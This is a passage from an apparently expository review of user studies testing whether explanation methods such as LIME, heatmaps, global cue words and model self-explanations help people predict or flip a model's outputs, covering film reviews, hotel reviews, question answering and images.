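### Four safeguards

Students in such a test can get the right answer without understanding the model, and Hase and Bansal describe their study as the first to combine four precautions against this. They kept the explained inputs and the tested inputs apart. They measured each student's accuracy on the same items before showing any explanations. They balanced the data so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, which meant a student who guessed the true label would score 50%. They also required students to answer every item, because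 letting them skip would favour explanations that are clear about a few inputs and useless for the rest.

They also balanced the changed inputs so that half of the changes flipped the prediction, which means that always answering "no change" would score 50% too. This makes the test fair, but fewer of the changes people ask about in practice may cause flips, so the scores don't show how often people would be right about those changes.

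### One film review, step by step

For the counterfactual simulation test, a program first made 10,000 altered copies of each input and randomly picked one that had the required prediction. For the income data, it changed one to three randomly chosen features to random new values. For reviews, it replaced up to five words with words of similar meaning or use.

In the first round, students saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the altered version. There were 32 such items, or 16 if time was short. In the second round, students saw the same items with an explanation of the original prediction, rated the explanation from 1 to 7 and made a new prediction. The effect of the explanations is the difference in accuracy between the rounds.

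One review began "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". It was positive, but the model classified it as negative. The altered version replaced "cynical" with "crass" and "serious" with "deliberate". LIME's explanation of the original started at 0.54 and added these weights:

| look | best | teenagers | they | cynical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.41 |

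The total is below 0.5, so the prediction is negative. Without "cynical", the total would be 0.59 and the prediction would be positive. But the altered review also contains "crass", which has no weight in the explanation because it wasn't in the original review. The student has to guess how the model treats "crass", and a student who thinks it is as negative as "cynical" would predict no change.

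This explanation gives the total as well as the list of scores, so the student can see how far the prediction is from the cut-off. The loan applicants in the earlier examples mostly couldn't see this.

The forward simulation test relied more on memory. Students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then predicted the same new outputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

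### What the explanations added

The first two columns of results combine the forward and counterfactual tests, while the last combines the two datasets. Changes are in percentage points.

| | Income data | Film reviews | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.74% | 62.67% | 63.13% |
| LIME | **+11.25** | +0.99 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +5.01 | +1.71 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +1.68 | +3.68 | **+9.53** |
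| Decision Boundary | +5.27 | −1.93 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +0.33 | +3.80 | +7.36 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level, with p = .014 for LIME and p = .032 for Prototype. LIME's gain on the income data would raise a typical student's accuracy from about 71% to 82%, eliminating more than a third of the errors. This is evidence that an attribution can help people predict what a model will do, at least when it comes with the total and the reader has some training.

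Hase and Bansal don't separately report LIME's gain on the counterfactual test with income data, which would be the most relevant figure for what-if questions. Across both datasets, LIME's gain on that test was 5.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±10.59, which ranges from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of almost 16. The study was too small to rule out even a fairly large benefit, so it doesn't show that LIME fails to help with changed inputs.

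LIME may have worked better on the income data than on the reviews because the inputs changed in different ways. If a person's education changes, the new value has no weight of its own, but the student can see whether education was among the five listed features. If none of the listed features changed, it is sensible to predict that the model's output won't change either. In a review, however, a replacement word can introduce a meaning that was absent from the original.

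In one of the study's failures, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive but the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME gave the original a starting value of 0.91 and listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04 in magnitude. The alteration replaced three of those words, but removing their weights would still leave a total of at least 0.83, so a student doing the arithmetic would confidently predict "positive". Students got only 7 of 13 answers right after seeing the explanations, and no method improved its users' accuracy on this item.

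### Chance, practice and the Composite explanation

One reason to be careful with the 11.25-point result is that Hase and Bansal tested ten combinations of method and dataset. If no explanation had any effect and the results were independent, at least one would still have a p-value of .014 or lower about 13% of the time.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that the students always worked without explanations first and with them second, so they may also have improved partly because they had seen the items before. Such practice should have helped users of the other four methods too, and on the income data they gained about 3 points on average. Subtracting this from LIME's gain as a rough estimate of the practice effect leaves about 8 points, which is within LIME's margin of error of ±8.83.

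The Composite result is also puzzling. Its users saw the LIME explanation along with three others, which they could have ignored, but they gained only 0.33 points on the income data. The extra explanations may have hindered them, or the few LIME users may have been lucky. The margins of error are too wide to rule out either possibility.

Prototype's success is also hard to compare with the results for attributions. Prototype is itself a neural network, so its users were predicting a different model from LIME's users. Its explanations combined a similar case with feature scores. The study can't separate the benefits of these two parts from each other, or from any difference in how predictable the two networks are.

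### Ratings didn't show which explanations helped

Students rated LIME highest on average for both datasets, at 5.36 out of 7 for income and 4.78 for reviews. They rated Prototype lowest on the income data, at 4.20, although it was the only method with a clear benefit in the counterfactual test.

Hase and Bansal also checked whether students predicted the model's output on an altered input more accurately when they had rated the explanation highly. On the income data, the 95% interval for the effect of a rating of 5 instead of 4 ran from a 2.6-point drop in accuracy to a 5.3-point gain. The range for reviews was almost the same. They acknowledge that a modest relationship is still possible, but the ratings can't replace testing people's predictions.

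The evidence on this is mixed. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), people judged whether a system would correctly answer a question about a picture, and explanations they rated as more helpful were more likely to help them.

### Feedback helped more than heatmaps

An earlier and much larger study of such a system, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), found that explanations made no statistically significant difference to how well people predicted it. In the study, 280 online workers made 28,000 predictions. Some predicted whether the system would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. Some groups also saw one of three explanations, which were a heatmap of the parts of the picture and question that the system attended to, a heatmap from Grad-CAM (an attribution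 method for image networks), and a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers.

When workers learned after each of 50 practice pictures what the system had done, their accuracy in predicting its exact answers on new pictures rose from 21.27% to 51.11%. Their accuracy in predicting whether it would be right rose by 13.09 percentage points. They learned patterns in the system's answers, such as that it often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. This feedback gives people the model's outputs on many inputs, information that Bilodeau and colleagues showed an attribution for one input may not contain.

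A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap predicted the system's failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and ordinary image features. Workers without feedback were right about 63% of the time, and explanations didn't significantly improve their accuracy. So the heatmaps seem to have carried information that people couldn't use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that in their own trial runs they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

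The later study that found a link between ratings and usefulness also found that explanations helped people anticipate the system's wrong answers. The two studies used different explanations, so their results may differ because of the explanations rather than the task.

### Too many coefficients

People can also struggle with an explanation that is complete and exact. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants on a linear model of New York apartment prices. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its coefficients. The researchers chose test apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature versions predicted the same rounded price.

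These coefficients are better than attributions for what-if questions. Participants who saw two coefficients predicted the model's output most accurately. Those who saw eight did worst, behind even participants who had seen only the model's predictions for ten practice apartments. This makes it more plausible that the Composite explanation failed because it contained too much information, and it is a reason not to give an applicant every number that the arithmetic requires.

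Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting the model. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the strange layout, so participants who saw the coefficients had probably overlooked the layout among the numbers.

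### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues designed their own test to avoid the problems they saw in Hase and Bansal's. It had 1,150 participants and several further precautions:

- Separate groups worked with and without explanations, so that nobody saw the same items twice.
- Nobody saw the true labels, which have no bearing on what the model will output.
- One group received a dummy heatmap that had nothing to do with the model, in case any heatmap at all makes people pay closer attention.
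- Participants could look back at the examples during the test, which removed the burden on memory.

The experiment compared six attribution methods on three tasks. Participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures shown without explanations. They did this three times.

Attributions helped on two of the tasks. In the first, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people without explanations predicted its output correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps. The second task was to predict how a model sorted leaves from two plant families. Accuracy was 78.6% without explanations and 86.3% with SmoothGrad. The dummy heatmaps made little difference on either task, so closer attention doesn't explain the gains.

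On the third task, which used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes that the model often confused, none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. If the heatmap highlights snow, a person can guess what would happen if the same animal stood on grass. But if it highlights a fox's ears, the person still doesn't know whether the model responds to their shape, size or colour, and so can't predict the effect of different ears. Consistent with this explanation, attributions were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could explain the pattern.

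The methods that scored best on a standard measure of faithfulness to the model weren't the most useful to people. If anything, methods with higher scores tended to be slightly less useful.

### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of an explanation's accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, but random wiggles of similar size hid this feature. A heatmap marked the stretch, and the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways by different amounts for different groups. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

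| Overlap between heatmap and true stretch | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive, but the groups with 70% and 55% overlap did clearly worse than the group with a perfect heatmap. A method that is moderately wrong can therefore leave people close to guessing. Colin and colleagues may have missed this effect because their six methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness.

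Of the 51 people who had a perfect heatmap, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, but many of the others stayed near chance. Only 14 could say that the AI was responding to peaks and valleys. The heatmap again showed where to look, but participants had to work out what mattered there. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment shows how much worse people predict with inaccurate heatmaps than with accurate ones, but not how much an accurate heatmap helps compared with none.

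Baer and colleagues' findings also help explain the weak results for ratings. In the group with perfect heatmaps, people who rated the explanations highly tended to predict somewhat better (correlations between 0.28 and 0.43). In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

The experiment had about 50 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point difference. Hase and Bansal compared each student with themselves, which requires fewer people, but they guaranteed only three full tests for each combination of method and dataset.

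### Finding a change that works

A loan applicant has a harder task than predicting the effect of a given change, because they must first think of a change. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this with 340 participants, who learned about a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Some studied the weights of a linear approximation to the network, some a small decision tree, and some both. All participants then had to flip the network's prediction by changing one feature. Other studies have tested this by having crowdworkers edit hotel reviews.

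On the wine data, participants who had studied weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those who had studied the tree. On the mushroom data, the difference was not significant. Unlike a local attribution, the weights were the same for every input. The study shows that the task is hard, but not how much the weights helped, because every participant saw some form of explanation. The 340 participants had all passed a short check that they understood the explanations, which another 300 people failed.

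The approximation probably caused some of the failures. In computer simulations of the participants, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that success rates rose when a simulated user moved the feature well past the point where the explanation predicted a flip. The network's real boundary must often have been beyond that point, so a person could choose the right feature and direction and still stop too soon.

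Neither of these 2026 experiments repeats Hase and Bansal's test of LIME on altered tabular data with more people, so they neither confirm nor overturn the 11-point gain it found. Other researchers have moved from attributions to written explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a language model's explanations of its own answers helped people predict its answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Because tests on people are hard to scale up, researchers now often use language models in place of participants, although *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make predictions without using the explanation.

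## Crowdworkers editing hotel reviews to change a classifier's verdict

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) asked people to find changes that would alter a model's output, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did. Participants guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review fake or genuine, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its answer and, if possible, flip it.

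In prediction-only studies like Hase and Bansal's, people have to work out how everything in an input combines into one output. Arora and colleagues considered this too difficult for people who have seen only a few examples. Someone who has learned only that a classifier associates "my husband" with fake reviews may still guess most outputs wrongly, but can use that knowledge to edit a review. An editing task can therefore detect partial understanding that a prediction test would miss.

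### Thirty reviews and two classifiers

The reviews came from a standard collection of 1,600 about Chicago hotels. Half are genuine, and crowdworkers who had not stayed at the hotels wrote the other half. People can tell the genuine reviews from the fake ones only about 60% of the time, so participants were unlikely to start with a good idea of what a classifier uses to separate them.

Arora and colleagues used two classifiers. One was a logistic regression, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores word order. The other was BERT, a neural network that processes words in context. The logistic regression was 87.8% accurate, and BERT was 89.8% accurate.

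They recruited 173 online workers and divided them into seven groups of about 25. Each classifier had a control group that saw no explanations. For the logistic regression, another group saw words highlighted according to their weights. The other four groups worked with BERT and saw one of these explanations:

- highlights from LIME
- highlights from Integrated Gradients
- highlights from a "student", a linear model trained to imitate BERT
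- the student's highlights plus a list of global cue words, the 20 words with the largest student weights for each class

The researchers trained the student on about 13,700 more hotel reviews, using BERT's predictions as the labels. The student's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of these reviews. The student gives a word the same weight in every review, whereas LIME and Integrated Gradients compute new scores for each review.

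Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. A test review followed every two training reviews, because the students in Hase and Bansal's study had struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they took a separate test at the end. For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output and then had three minutes to edit the text. They saw the new prediction and confidence a few seconds after each edit. The highlights also updated during training, but participants saw no explanations during the test.

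In one example, the classifier classified a complaint about rude staff and dusty rooms as fake. The worker changed "The rooms looked nice" in photographs to "The rooms were nice", which lowered the classifier's confidence by 1.3 points, to 96.8%. Edits could not change the experience the review described. Workers could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not add "The staff was unfriendly". They earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped verdict.

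### What the explanations changed

The table gives averages for each group. Flips are percentages of reviews, and confidence drops are in percentage points. Bold marks a difference from the same classifier's control group that is significant at the 5% level.

| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Flips, training | Flips, test | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
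| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, its own weights | 54.5% | **36.7%** | 16.0% | **21.3** | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | **23.6%** | 13.6% | **16.5** | 10.4 |
| BERT, student weights | 60.5% | **32.2%** | 21.3% | **22.6** | 14.9 |
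| BERT, student weights and global cue words | 55.7% | **40.6%** | **31.6%** | **29.9** | **23.6** |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. This measure was unlikely to show much improvement, because it pools all 30 reviews, including those participants saw before they had learned anything. Participants may also have been judging whether the reviews were fake instead of predicting the classifier's verdict. If people classify 60% of reviews correctly, BERT classifies 90% correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, their answers will match BERT's 58% of the time, which is close to what every BERT group scored. Hase and Bansal's balanced data had avoided this problem.

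### Exact weights, mostly forgotten

The weights of a logistic regression are close to an ideal explanation because they are exact and apply to every review. When participants could see the weights, they flipped the classifier's verdict on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for the control group. With the weights hidden, their advantage shrank to one percentage point (16.0% against 15.0%).

The test confidence drop is weak evidence that participants did remember something. It was 8.9 points for people who had seen the weights and 5.9 for the control group, a small difference. Arora and colleagues describe this difference as significant at the 5% level in their text, but in their table of estimated effects they mark it as significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

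An edit can lower the classifier's confidence without flipping its prediction, because a flip also depends on how confident the classifier was before the edit. In a logistic regression, an edit adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. A review that the classifier calls fake with 60% confidence has log-odds of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and an edit that removes this much brings it to the cut-off. At 96.8% confidence, the log-odds are about 3.41, so the same edit lowers the confidence by only 1.5 points and the classifier still calls the review fake. Participants could therefore know which words to change and still not flip the prediction.

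This also makes it risky to compare a group's training and test results, and comparing groups within the same phase is fairer. The control group for the logistic regression flipped more reviews at test than in training, although its average confidence drop was smaller. The test reviews were different, and some may have started close to the cut-off, where a small drop is enough to flip the prediction and end the task.

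### Local attributions helped only while visible, if at all

For BERT, Integrated Gradients raised the flip rate in training from 15.0% to 23.6%, though the interval for the estimated gain is wide, from 0.6 to 16.9 points. This suggests that a local attribution can help people change a model's output, at least when they can check every attempt. Participants also got new highlights after each edit, so they could make a small change, see whether it worked and then consult an attribution for the edited review.

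In the test phase, the gain was only about one point, with an interval from −6.7 to 9.1. The study therefore doesn't rule out a moderate lasting benefit, but it provides no evidence of one.

Even in training, with the highlights in front of them, LIME users flipped 14.4% of reviews, slightly fewer than the control group. They followed the highlights more closely than any other group did. Among LIME users, 67% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected if people chose words at random. But editing these words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the student.

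Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, found a similar gap between having an explanation and learning from it. They used the same collection of reviews, but their participants judged whether each review was really fake. After a short tutorial, people with no further help were right about 60% of the time. People who also saw coloured highlights, which showed whether a linear classifier associated each word with fake or genuine reviews, were right about 70% of the time. Since the classifier was right 86% of the time, people could improve by following the colours without understanding anything. Highlights that showed only a word's importance, without the direction, made no significant difference.

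### Words that matter in every review

The global cue words were the only explanation with a clear benefit at test. The group that had studied them flipped 31.6% of the test reviews, while the control group flipped 12.4%. Confidence dropped by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the control group. The interval for the gain in flips, 10.8 to 26.6 points, is well above zero.

People who had seen only the student's highlights flipped 21.3% of the verdicts. That is more than the control group flipped, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The list probably accounts for much of the benefit, although the intervals for the two student groups overlap.

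A list of cue words is easier to reuse than a set of highlights. A high local score for "husband" applies to only one review, and the same word may contribute less in the next one or push the other way. The list identifies words that tend to push BERT in one direction across thousands of reviews, including words absent from the review being edited. LIME gave Hase and Bansal's students no weight for the new word "crass", but an editor with a list of words that BERT associates with genuine reviews can look for a way to add one. Participants did this, and 18.2% of their insertions at test contained a cue word, about the same share as in training (17.1%).

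In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a logistic regression on the same collection and found that "Chicago", "luxury" and "husband" pointed to fake reviews, while "bathroom", "location" and "small" pointed to genuine ones. When they highlighted words like these for eight people in a lab study, all eight were confused about why the words mattered, and many made up reasons. But someone who only wants to flip the classifier's prediction can try deleting "Chicago" without knowing why it counts towards "fake".

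More surprisingly, the student's highlights also did better than the local methods during training, even though LIME and Integrated Gradients then described BERT's behaviour on the specific review being edited. Participants flipped 32.2% of reviews with the student's highlights, compared with 23.6% for Integrated Gradients and 14.4% for LIME. The student only approximates BERT, but its weights, unlike Integrated Gradients scores, estimate what an edit will do.

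The student's weights summarise BERT's outputs on thousands of reviews, so its users had much more information about BERT than people who saw attributions only for the reviews they were editing. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of global versus local explanations. A list of the words with the highest average LIME or Integrated Gradients scores over thousands of reviews might have worked just as well, but Arora and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test whether giving the logistic regression's users a list would fix the forgetting there.

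*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) compares LIME's weights, which don't indicate where they apply, with rules that specify the conditions under which a prediction almost always holds. In simulations on census and hospital data, the rules gave more accurate predictions for new inputs than the weights did when both covered the same share of inputs.

Even with cue words, participants failed to flip more than two-thirds of the test reviews, and the list of words doesn't show how far a review is from the cut-off. A cue word can also stop working on different inputs. When Qu and colleagues applied their word-based classifier to hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, its F1 score, which combines the share of fakes it catches with the share of flagged reviews that are fake, fell from 0.88 to 0.70. Fake reviews of those hotels tend to mention the hotel's city instead of Chicago. The more general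 pattern, that fake reviews often name the hotel and city, carries over better than the word "Chicago".

The benefit may not last long either. The test reviews were mixed in with the training reviews, so participants had always seen the list recently. They also worked on their own computers and could have written the list down. The study shows that people could use the cue words after the list disappeared from the screen, but not that they would remember them a week later.

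### A control group that could query the model

Participants, including those in the control groups, made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the classifier's output on about 225 different inputs. Even without any explanation, a participant could delete "husband", see the confidence change and try something else. Bin Rawshan and colleagues, by contrast, didn't tell participants whether their changes had flipped the prediction.

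People can learn about a model just by trying changes to its input. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, feedback on a system's answers improved people's predictions far more than heatmaps did. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) let people change the inputs to an image model. Twenty participants found this useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and one said it helped them build rules about how input changes affect the output.

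The control groups were therefore a demanding comparison. Arora and colleagues found no lasting gain from LIME or Integrated Gradients beyond what people achieve by experimenting with BERT directly. Participants also saw live outputs during the test and could find flips by trial and error, so the control group's 12.4% doesn't measure how well its members understood BERT.

A bank's customers usually can't run its model even once, let alone 225 times, though a narrator with access to the model could run it for them. The study didn't compare people with and without highlights when neither group could query the model, which is the relevant comparison for a customer who has only an attribution.

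## Question answering: predicting a model's other answers from highlighted text

Someone who has only an attribution can't experiment the way the hotel-review editors did. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, measured how useful an attribution is under that restriction, using models that answer questions about a passage of text. They replaced the human predictor with a simple formula that uses the attribution for the original passage to forecast whether the model's answer will change when someone edits the text. The formula doesn't use the model's output on any edited version.

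### From a hypothesis to a threshold

One of their questions is "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?" It comes from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The passage describes Walter as a German physicist and Eyharts as a general in the French Air Force. The test has four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, in this case that it compares the two nationalities.
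2. Put "French" or "German" in each of the two places, which gives four versions of the passage, and run the model on all of them. If the answer ever changes, the hypothesis counts as true.
3. Compute a factor from the attribution for the original version alone. Here it is $f = \sum_{i\in P} s_i$, the sum of the scores $s_i$ of the words in $P$, which are "French" and "German".
4. Forecast a change if $f$ is above a threshold.

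Ye and colleagues did this for 50 yes-or-no questions, and the answer changed for 52% of them. High scores could mislead. When one question asked whether two films were documentaries, Integrated Gradients gave the word "documentary" a high score in both places, so a reader would naturally assume the model was comparing the two. But the model still answered "yes" when either or both films became romances.

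A second test used 50 two-part questions. One asked for the seating capacity of the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team. The researchers added a sentence about an arena in Munich with 5,000 seats. A model that ignores the part about the team might answer 5,000. The factor used for prediction was the share of the question's total importance that fell on its main part, which in this example is the part about seating capacity. A high share meant that the added sentence was more likely to fool the model.

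The third test used 276 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, with distracting sentences that other researchers had written. Its factor was the importance of the names and numbers in the question, since a model that uses them should be less affected by the distracting sentences.

### Which attributions forecast best

| Basis of the forecast | Yes-or-no questions | Two-part questions | SQuAD with distractions |
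|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| The model's confidence in its first answer | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| LIME | 72.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| DiffMask | 66.0% | 68.0% | 57.6% |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0% | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
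| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

The last three methods score pairs of words instead of single words. Attention attribution uses the model's attention scores, which control how much each word draws on every other word as the network processes the text. It applies the Integrated Gradients calculation to these scores, raising them all from zero at once. But the scores in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, so Ye and colleagues changed one layer at a time. With $A_i$ for the attention scores of layer $i$ and $F_{/i}$ for the model's output when only that layer changes, the attribution is

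$$A_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/i}(\alpha A_i)}{\partial A_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. This new method had the highest accuracy in all three tests, although its lead over SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the two-part questions was not statistically significant.

These accuracies are optimistic, because each method used the threshold that worked best on the test questions themselves. Ye and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the probability that a question whose answer changed has a higher factor than one whose answer didn't. On the yes-or-no questions, the model's confidence had an AUC of 49.8%, no better than chance, but still reached 64% accuracy with its best threshold. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were only 8 points more accurate. Their AUCs of 70.5% to 75.2% show that they carried some information, but less than the gap between 72%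 and 52% suggests.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pairs of words suit this task better than single words. But on the yes-or-no questions, the two older pair methods did worse than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so only one pair method had an advantage there. Later results are also mixed. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), pairs of phrases had the highest sufficiency in 7 of 12 comparisons and single words in 3, but on one fact-checking dataset both word pairs and phrase pairs did little or no better than random highlights.

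A lone attribution also doesn't supply the threshold. To set it, Ye and colleagues needed the model's answers on edited passages for many questions. They also had to know which words someone would edit. With this information, attributions predicted changes better than chance on average, which is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that attributions can't guarantee better-than-chance predictions. But reordering the paragraphs often changed the model's answer, and Ye and colleagues say that current attribution methods can't indicate this.

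### Attributions put into sentences

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth turned attributions into prose explanations and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as the predictor. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. A model answers the first question, and GPT-5-mini predicts that model's answer to the second, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with it.

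The researchers used attributions from MExGen to explain answers from three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. MExGen, a method from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), scores each part of the input by how much altering it changes the model's answer. The researchers applied it first to the sentences of the passage, then to the words in the highest-scoring sentence.

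The table shows the explanations for one question, "Who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805?", which a model answered with "Arthur Woolf". The gains are averaged over all 1,204 pairs and given in percentage points of exact match, the share of predictions identical to the model's actual answer.

| Explanation | What it contains in the example | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
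| Top sentence | The full sentence about Woolf's invention in 1804 and his patent in 1805 | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top word | "Arthur" | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence and word | Both of the above | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite by GPT-4o-mini | Woolf patented the engine in 1805 | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | The text links Woolf to the patent | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
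| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | Woolf patented the engine in 1805, not 1804 | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The two examples that the paper prints in full show why single words didn't help. In both, the top word is part of the answer, which the predictor already had.

The rewrite is more surprising, because GPT-4o-mini received the selected sentence and word with instructions to add nothing. In the example it left out the invention of 1804, so a predictor with a second question about that invention would find the answer in the quoted sentence but not the rewrite. A narrator that condenses a table of SHAP values can lose information in the same way. But omissions may not explain the whole difference, since the rewrites averaged about 31 words and the quoted sentences, with their introductory phrase, about 36. Adding the top word to the quoted sentence also nearly halved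 the gain for Llama, even though the predictor had lost no information. GPT-5-mini seems sensitive to wording for reasons unrelated to content.

### What the extra points consist of

Much of the gain from the top sentence may come from showing the predictor part of the passage, rather than from the attribution. In the paper's formal description, the predictor receives the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. One of the paper's examples suggests that the predictor did not see the passage. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, but without an explanation the predictor answered "1890", which is hard to understand if it had seen the passage.

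If the predictor didn't have access to the passage, quoting a sentence from it supplied some of the text the model would use to answer. That text would improve predictions about any competent reader of the passage, regardless of what the attribution revealed about this model.

Hong and Roth controlled for the effect of quoting any sentence. For Llama, randomly chosen sentences raised exact match by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence, so about 12 points depend on which sentence the predictor gets. But choosing that sentence may not require attribution. In the printed examples, the top sentence contains the model's first answer, so anyone with the passage could find it by searching for that answer. The study did not test sentences chosen this way, and it tested random sentences only for Llama.

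The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9. After reading the top sentence, the two predictors gave the same answer in only 29% of cases.

In another of the paper's experiments, the predictor had the passage. The researchers trained a small model to imitate each larger model, with or without explanations in the training data, then tested it on the second questions with the passage but no explanation. Adding templated attributions to the training data changed exact match by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Unlike the earlier test, this one also required the small model to retain what it learned from the explanations, so the passage may not be the only reason for the lower gains.

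Even a large gain would be weak evidence about what-if questions, because the second question is new rather than a small change to the input. In one pair, the first question is what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, and the second is what type of group it is. The passage, which is the only thing the attribution scores, stays the same. For a loan applicant, the equivalent would be using the explanation of a refusal to predict other outputs of the bank's model for the same file. Ye and colleagues' edits are much closer to asking what would happen if the applicant's income were higher.

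### Reasoning that predicts other models too

Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions the most. To check how much of this gain was specific to the model that wrote the reasoning, the researchers gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answer.

| Reasoning written by | Gain in predicting Llama | Gain in predicting Mistral | Gain in predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
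| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning was the best guide to its answers, adding 21.5 points on average, compared with 19.6 for another model's reasoning. About nine-tenths of the gain was therefore available without any explanation from the model being predicted, presumably because the reasoning describes the passage and the task.

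*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports related problems when the predictors are language models. They had to guess the outputs of text classifiers, on test sets where the classifier was wrong half of the time. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the class names were right more than 70% of the time, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Giving them LIME's word scores improved their accuracy only slightly. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best "explanation" they compared was one that only revealed which class each label stood for, with no information about how the classifier worked. The predictors were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better.

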